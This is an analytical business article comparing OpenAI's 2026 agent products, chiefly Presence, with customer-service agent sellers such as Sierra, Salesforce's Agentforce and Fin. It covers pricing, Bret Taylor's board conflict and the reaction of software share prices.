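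OpenAI says it labels sponsored agents, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers, and doesn't recommend businesses more often if they pay. The separation matters because someone who asks ChatGPT for the best light tent expects a comparison of the whole market, while a camping shop's agent exists to sell what the shop stocks. A shopper who misses the label could mistake a sales pitch for neutral advice.

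OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue passed $1 billion in August, giving the company a growing financial reason to let advertising influence ChatGPT's recommendations. It would also lose users' trust if they caught it doing so. Researchers could test OpenAI's promise by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a business starts to advertise, then comparing how often it recommends that business.

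### Building on the API

A company with its own programmers can instead build an agent on OpenAI's API, including one that talks on the phone. This gives it the most control. The broadband company could decide how the agent verifies Ruiz, keep every log on its own servers and replace the model without asking OpenAI's engineers. But it would have to build the billing connection, staged calls, graders and handoffs that come with a Presence deployment.

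Since 20 November, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models have needed the company's approval. This shouldn't prevent customers from setting up their own agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that an app doesn't need approval merely because it uses a model in its own features. A billing agent would not normally need approval, but a firm that resells access to the models would.

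The contract leaves some risk with a customer that builds its own agent. Under the May 2025 version of its standard agreement, OpenAI must notify the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, and must give 30 days' notice. Five business days is little time to retest a phone agent, so the customer should keep its test calls ready to run.

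### ChatGPT Work and dots

Two other OpenAI products complicate the choice for work inside a company. ChatGPT Work can carry out long tasks, including scheduled ones, for the person who requests them. *ChatGPT agents in 2026* (Pangan, 2026) distinguishes it from workspace agents, which teams build to share. If only the billing manager reads the Friday report, a scheduled task in ChatGPT Work may be enough.

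Dots are always-on agents for ongoing responsibilities. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer, works in the apps its user connects and has limits on what it can do alone. OpenAI offers dots to small businesses as part of ChatGPT Business. A dot might watch the refund figures all week and alert the manager on Tuesday to a sudden rise that a weekly report would not show until Friday.

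Both products overlap with workspace agents but do little to replace Presence or Business Agents, because they work for the user rather than the user's customers. Pangan warns that an agent isn't safe for customers just because it can run repeatedly. The distinction is sound because no employee checks the agent's answers before customers see them, though Pangan's employer, eesel AI, sells customer service software and benefits from it.

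### The five options compared

| Product | Who builds the agent | Who talks to it | How its access is set | Who tests it | How OpenAI sells it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | OpenAI's engineers or selected partners, with the customer | Customers or employees, by voice or chat | By the agent's job, in each deployment | The engineers and the customer, before launch | By negotiation, to customers it accepts |
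| Frontier | The customer's staff, OpenAI's engineers or other suppliers | Mostly employees, in ChatGPT and business applications | Through each agent's own identity | The builders, with Frontier's evaluation tools | Through its sales team, with no public price |
| Workspace agents | The customer's staff | Colleagues, in ChatGPT and Slack | Through each user's login or a shared one | The person who builds it | With a ChatGPT plan, plus credits |
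| Business Agents | The business | Shoppers, in ChatGPT | By the product and policy information the business supplies | The business | Free during the beta; advertising costs extra |
| API | The customer's programmers | Anyone the customer chooses | In the customer's own software | The customer | By usage |

The table doesn't show how much harm a mistake can do, which is often the best guide to how much testing an agent needs.

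### Which product fits three common needs

A workspace agent suits a team's weekly report because the readers already use ChatGPT or Slack, the work follows the same steps each time, and a person can check the result before anyone relies on it. If the billing manager used to spend two hours on the report and now spends 15 minutes checking a draft, she saves 91 hours a year. That could easily justify an afternoon of her time setting up the agent, though not months of engineers' time. She should keep checking the totals, because the agent might report no refunds if someone renames a column in the spreadsheet.

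A Business Agent is worth trying for the camping shop's product questions if the shop is in the United States and qualifies. It is currently free, and the shop can prepare by improving its product data, which should also help ChatGPT describe its tents correctly. But the agent reaches only people already using ChatGPT. The shop would need a different agent for customers on its own website, and one that can look up orders for customers asking where their parcels are. It could build both on the API, though a small shop may not have the programmers.

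A bank that wants an AI agent to answer its phone line needs Presence or an agent built on the API. Workspace agents work in ChatGPT and Slack, and Business Agents talk to shoppers in ChatGPT, so neither is designed to answer a phone. The bank also needs strong identity checks, a full record of each call and a quick route to a person, because a mistake could send a customer's savings to a thief. Presence makes more sense for a large bank without a voice engineering team, if OpenAI accepts the bank as a customer. A bank with such a team might prefer the API, since it could control the identity check and change models.

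A small bank with 500 calls a month may want neither. At the broadband company's costs and savings per call, the bank would save $1,500 a month and need 25 years to recover the $450,000 cost of the engineers. It would do better to keep its staff on the phones and use workspace agents to help them with paperwork.

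## Sierra, Salesforce and other sellers of customer service agents

Sierra, Decagon, Salesforce and Fin all sell customer service agents that do much the same work as Presence, and some of them use OpenAI's models. OpenAI can earn money when those companies win customers, but since launching Presence in July 2026, it may also be competing with them for the same customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches Presence for Enterprise AI Agents* describes the launch as a move beyond supplying models and into the software that companies need to make those models useful.

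OpenAI still sells these companies its models through the API, with good reason, since it has too few installers to serve every buyer itself. It didn't say at the launch whether these companies would get each new model as early as Presence does.

### Bret Taylor's two jobs

Bret Taylor runs Sierra, chairs OpenAI's board and was previously co-chief executive of Salesforce, all of which now compete for customer service work. He joined OpenAI's board in November 2023, as part of the deal that brought Sam Altman back as chief executive, and launched Sierra three months later with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive.

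*OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself* (Robison, 2024) reported that Taylor saw no inherent conflict at the time and didn't think Sierra competed directly with OpenAI. Sierra bought models from OpenAI and others and sold a finished product to businesses, while OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence. He promised to stay out of decisions "whenever there is a potential for overlap". Presence is also a finished product for businesses, which has removed most of that distinction.

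Taylor still chaired OpenAI's board on 23 November 2026, according to *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether he stayed out of the board's decisions on Presence.

Taylor can step out of a vote fairly easily, but it is harder for him to avoid information that would help Sierra. For example, if OpenAI's board discussed a plan to halve the price of a voice model in six months, knowing about it would help Sierra decide what to charge on a three-year contract, even though the plan isn't about Presence. If Taylor left every discussion that could affect Sierra, he would miss much of OpenAI's business strategy, including Frontier and the Deployment Company. Robison points out that Reid Hoffman, another investor with interests in AI start-ups, gave up his seat on OpenAI's board to avoid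 the appearance of such conflicts.

US antitrust law generally bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, even if that person abstains from votes. The ban doesn't apply when the competing sales make up less than 2% of either company's total. If OpenAI had annual sales of $10 billion, for example, it would be exempt as long as less than $200 million of them competed with Sierra. The law also gives directors a year to resolve a conflict that arises after they take the job. Taylor's position may therefore be lawful for now, but the exemption would be harder to rely on if Presence succeeded.

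The conflict could favour either company. State of AI's *OpenAI Just Shipped Your Startup. As a Feature* (2026) treats Taylor's role at OpenAI as an advantage for Sierra. But a bank that buys from Sierra might worry that Sierra's chief executive has duties to a competitor. It can ask Sierra what information Taylor and OpenAI withhold from each other.

### Sierra since the launch

Sierra has kept growing since OpenAI launched Presence. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current contracts, passed $400 million in October 2026. In November it announced that it was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, up from $15.8 billion in May. The new valuation is about 75 times its annual recurring revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect Sierra to become many times larger.

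This is weak evidence that Sierra can withstand competition from Presence. Large companies take months to choose a supplier, so many of the contracts behind the $400 million probably date from before July. OpenAI also accepts only some of the companies that apply for Presence. Whether Sierra's early customers renew their contracts will be better evidence.

Sierra reports many more customers than OpenAI does for Presence. It says it works with hundreds of businesses, including JPMorganChase, HSBC and Wells Fargo. Stanciuc says that the insurer Guardian has assigned Sierra a million dental calls a year, and that Sierra's agents can take card payments.

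Customers also improve the two products in similar ways. Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) describes Ghostwriter, an AI tool that builds and tests agents, reviews their conversations and suggests experiments. Codex does similar work in Presence. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Sierra also launched Horizon in July, with agents that make calls and send texts over weeks or months, for example to refinance a loan. Horizon takes Sierra into outbound sales, which OpenAI listed as a use for Presence the same month.

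#### Partners as well as competitors

Sierra and Decagon were among the first six Frontier Partners. When OpenAI announced the scheme in February, it said the partners would work closely with it "to learn what customers need, design solutions, and support deployment". Five and a half months later, OpenAI launched Presence, which does the same work as the products Sierra and Decagon sell.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI used anything the partners told it. OpenAI could have learned from its own support line, or from its engineers' other customers, that billing calls suit agents. But a partner that explains why an insurer rejected the partner's first design gives useful advice to a future competitor. Decagon has the same problem as Sierra, but its chief executive is not on OpenAI's board. It can limit its dependence on OpenAI by using models from several developers, which State of AI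 says it does.

The partners still have a reason to stay. A company that runs its agents on Frontier may want Sierra or Decagon to answer its phones, and both sellers would lose that business if their agents didn't work with the platform. OpenAI would struggle to describe Frontier as open to other suppliers' agents if the best-known suppliers left.

### Salesforce, Agentforce and Fin

Salesforce sells the software in which many companies keep their customer records. In 2024 it added Agentforce, a product for building agents that use those records. Chen (2026) reports in *Agentforce ARR Tops 200% as Salesforce Stock Falls 3%* that Agentforce's recurring revenue grew by more than 200% in consecutive quarters. Such growth is easier from a small base, and revenue growth doesn't measure how many customer problems the agents solve.

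An agent takes less work to install if its seller's software already holds the customer records. If Ana Ruiz's broadband company keeps its customers' details in Salesforce, an Agentforce agent can find her account without a new connection, whereas engineers installing Presence would have to build one. But Ruiz's refund also depends on the invoices and the warehouse's record of her modem. If those are in other systems, choosing Agentforce avoids the work of building only one of the three connections.

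Salesforce can also make it harder for other companies' software to reach the data it stores. In 2025 it restricted how such software could copy and search messages in Slack, which it owns. It could similarly hinder Presence by charging more for access or limiting how many requests an agent may send. Its customers would object, since they regard the records as theirs, and some would start looking for another place to keep them.

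Salesforce's difficulty is that it has traditionally charged per employee. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Bret Taylor on Sierra's $350M raise, beating incumbent SaaS* (2025), Taylor argued that such fees give a seller's staff a reason to protect their customers' headcount. He has an obvious interest in the argument, but the arithmetic is sound. If a company pays $150 a month for each of 500 support workers and agents let it manage with 300, the seller loses $30,000 of its $75,000 monthly fee unless it earns that much from the agents.

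In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy Fin (formerly Intercom) for about $3.6 billion. Fin charges by results, so Salesforce would gain a product that earns more as it replaces more human work. It isn't clear whether the sale has closed. In late November, Stanciuc still described it only as an agreement.

The purchase could worry some of Fin's customers, because Fin also works with support software from Salesforce's competitors, such as Zendesk. A company that chose Fin to avoid depending on Salesforce should ask how long those connections will last and whether its contract guarantees them.

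Salesforce is moving towards OpenAI's original business too. In September it presented Koa, its first in-house AI model, which it designed for reasoning about customer records. Ehsan (2026) noted in *Why Salesforce's Homegrown AI Model Won't Move the Stock Until 2027* that customers couldn't buy it yet. In November, Salesforce and Microsoft announced Copilotforce, a partnership to bring customer information into Microsoft's AI products. If both projects work, Salesforce will need OpenAI less and have another way to reach office workers.

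Like OpenAI, Amazon and Google can offer their own models together with a support product. Amazon Connect is a cloud phone system that companies can use with AI agents, and Google sells similar software. Both companies sold to call centres long before Presence.

### Paying by conversation, result or action

Sellers of customer service agents charge in several ways, and the pricing method can matter more than the headline price. Fin became known for charging $0.99 per resolution. Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation, and in 2025 added an option to pay $0.10 per action, such as looking up an order. Both may have changed their prices since, and large customers negotiate.

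At those prices, a broadband company with 10,000 support chats a month would get very different bills. This example assumes that the agent takes four actions in each chat and resolves 60% of the chats:

| What the company pays for | Calculation | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation | 10,000 × $2.00 | $20,000 |
| Each resolution | 6,000 × $0.99 | $5,940 |
| Each action | 40,000 × $0.10 | $4,000 |

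Paying by action is cheapest here because the chats are simple. If the agent needed more than about six actions per chat, paying by resolution would cost less. Paying by action also means the customer pays for failed chats, so an agent that looks up four records without resolving the problem still costs $0.40. The totals exclude other subscription fees and the cost of staff who handle the remaining 4,000 chats.

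Buyers worry about budgets. Chen cites a survey of 500 finance leaders in which 79% of companies had overspent on AI in the past year. DoiT, which helped run the survey, sells tools for controlling cloud costs, so it benefits from that worry. Still, a company can forecast its number of chats more easily than the number of actions an agent will take.

Sierra does not publish a standard price. It emphasises charging for outcomes, such as a solved problem or a paid insurance claim, although Sacra reports that Sierra also charges by conversation volume. Zendesk is also moving towards charging for outcomes, according to Stanciuc.

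Charging by outcome gives the seller a reason to make the agent work, but it can also reward the wrong behaviour. Sierra's list of outcomes includes "a subscriber saved", meaning a customer who was going to cancel and didn't. If Ruiz calls to cancel and Sierra earns a fee only if she stays, Sierra will earn more from an agent that makes cancelling tedious than from one that does what she asks. The broadband company could reduce the risk by withholding the fee if she cancels within 60 days.

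The products differ in other ways that affect a buyer:

| Seller | How it charges | Whose models it uses | Access to customer records | Can customers build agents themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Presence) | Negotiated for each deployment | OpenAI's | Engineers connect the customer's systems | No |
| Sierra | By outcome or conversation volume | Several developers' | Connects to the customer's systems | Yes, with Ghostwriter |
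| Salesforce (Agentforce) | By conversation or action, among other options | Several developers'; its own Koa announced | Built in for records kept in Salesforce | Yes |
| Fin | By resolution | Its own and other developers' | Connects to its own and other companies' support software | Yes |

A company with a common problem and modest call volume has little reason to wait for Presence when it could try Fin or Agentforce. Presence is more attractive to a company that needs OpenAI's engineers to work with an unusual system, or one that wants to buy its model and agent from the same supplier.

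### Whether OpenAI can undercut its customers

A company that buys OpenAI's models pays OpenAI's profit on each call and then adds its own, while OpenAI pays only for the computing. The size of this advantage depends on the model's share of an agent's price. If a seller charges $0.99 per resolution and spends $0.20 of that on model access, OpenAI could cut the price only to about $0.79 with the same profit and other costs, even if its models cost nothing to run. That discount is useful, but a buyer might ignore it if the cheaper agent solved fewer problems.

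The advantage also shrinks as models get cheaper. State of AI says that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers bill for model use, fell by 99% in three years. Another such fall would cut the $0.20 to $0.002. Sellers' costs may fall more slowly, though, because they can spend the savings on stronger models or longer reasoning.

In the 2025 interview, Taylor spoke of AI cutting the cost of a customer service interaction from $20 to $0.02 and of companies paying for an immediate 50% saving. That saving would put the price at $10, and almost any competitor could afford to charge less if the interaction cost the seller only two cents. Real margins must be much smaller, because two cents won't pay for engineers, sales staff and testing, and Fin's price shows that some buyers already pay far less than $10.

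He also argued that businesses want to buy solutions to their problems, not raw models. That was a strong argument against a company that sold only models, but it is weaker against Presence because OpenAI now offers to solve those problems itself.

#### Who learns faster

OpenAI can use what it learns from Presence in its research. If agents keep mishearing email addresses, OpenAI can train its next voice model to recognize them better. Sierra can write better instructions, choose another model or adapt an existing one, but it can't change how OpenAI trains a new one.

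OpenAI needs many deployments for this to matter. An error that occurs once in 1,000 calls will appear about 1,000 times a year in Guardian's dental calls, but only ten times at a company with 10,000 calls. Sierra has hundreds of customers, while OpenAI has publicly shown Presence working only in its own deployment. OpenAI's standard terms also prevent it from training on Sierra's conversations unless Sierra agrees. For now, Sierra and Fin probably know more about how customer service agents fail, but OpenAI is better able to fix failures caused by the model.

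An established seller can work on both, as Fin has done with its own Apex model.

#### The freedom to switch models

A seller that uses several developers' models can switch when a better one appears. In Sierra's voice tests, the top-scoring model changed from an OpenAI model to an xAI model in eight months. Sierra could have switched its agents to the xAI model after retesting them, but a Presence customer would have had to wait for OpenAI to catch up.

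Switching also helps when a service fails. If each of two developers' services is unavailable 0.5% of the time, a call centre that depends on one loses about 3.6 hours a month. One that can use either loses about a minute if the failures are independent. The second figure is optimistic, because both services may run in the same data centre and fail together. The company also needs to test its backup model regularly, or it will discover the model's faults during an outage.

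OpenAI can argue that a single supplier is simpler, because its engineers can design the agent and adjust the model together, and the customer has fewer companies to contact when something breaks. But a single supplier also leaves the customer with less bargaining power over price. If OpenAI raises its prices, Sierra can threaten to move its work to Anthropic or Google, while a Presence customer would have to threaten to replace the whole agent.

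### The fall in software shares

Investors seemed to think Presence threatened more than call centres. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, a fund of software shares, fell by more than 3% after the launch, according to the AI in Marketing podcast *OpenAI's Presence Shakes Software Stocks; Marketers Adapt to AI-Driven Changes*. The podcast named Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, and HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software. The investment bank TD Cowen reportedly attributed much of the fall to Presence. A news item carried by the broker Webull said only that the launch "appeared to weigh on investor sentiment".

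The timing fits, but it can't show how much of the 3% Presence caused. Economists usually start by removing the part of a fall that the wider market explains:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly software shares usually move with the market, and α is their average daily drift, which is close to zero. As an invented example, suppose software shares fell 3% on a day when the market fell 1%. If β was 1.3, the market's fall would account for 1.3 points, leaving 1.7 unexplained. If the unexplained part typically varies by 1.2 points a day, a movement that large happens by chance about one day in six.

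If Presence caused the fall, we would also expect sellers of customer support software to have lost more than makers of, say, engineering design tools. Workday's fall could fit this pattern, since OpenAI offers Presence for questions about leave and payroll, but two companies are too few to tell.

Software investors were nervous before OpenAI announced Presence. *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption* (Lee and Salve, 2026) reported that shares fell around the world in February after Anthropic released legal tools for its Cowork product, and on 14 July IBM warned about customers' software spending. Most of the fall in Salesforce's share price also came before the announcement. By 22 June, a month before Presence, Salesforce was trading at around $152, down roughly 43% for the year. StockStory's *Why Salesforce (CRM) Shares Are Sliding Today* (2026) attributed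 the decline to a persistent fear that AI agents would erode software subscriptions.

Software shares had similar falls in the months after the launch. On 8 September, Salesforce lost about 4% and ServiceNow, which sells software for IT departments, about 5% when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revived the same fear, according to Insider Monkey's *GPT-6 Astra Wiped 4%-5% Off Salesforce and ServiceNow in a Day*. Both fell by similar amounts on 16 October, but *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread* (Moadel, 2026) attributed that to doubts about who would pay for the AI industry's expansion. Falls of 3% in a day were common enough in 2026 not to need their own explanation.

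Salesforce's shares recovered for a while, opening at $209.13 on 17 November, 38% above their June price, but fell 6% by mid-afternoon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Salesforce (CRM) Stock Falls 6.1% Today* (2026). *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) reported that they fell 9.5% in one day and 16% over that week, and that ServiceNow's shares were down almost 43% since January. Before the market opened on 4 December, Salesforce's shares were at $181.52, 19% above their June price but about a third below their price at the start of the year.

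The latest drop followed a disappointing forecast from Salesforce. *Kein Ende der Software-Sorgen* (2026) also linked the continuing pressure on the shares to a report of weak revenue at OpenAI. Investors may be at least as worried that businesses will spend less on AI than either company needs as they are that OpenAI will take Salesforce's customers. If competition from OpenAI were their main fear, the report should have helped the shares.
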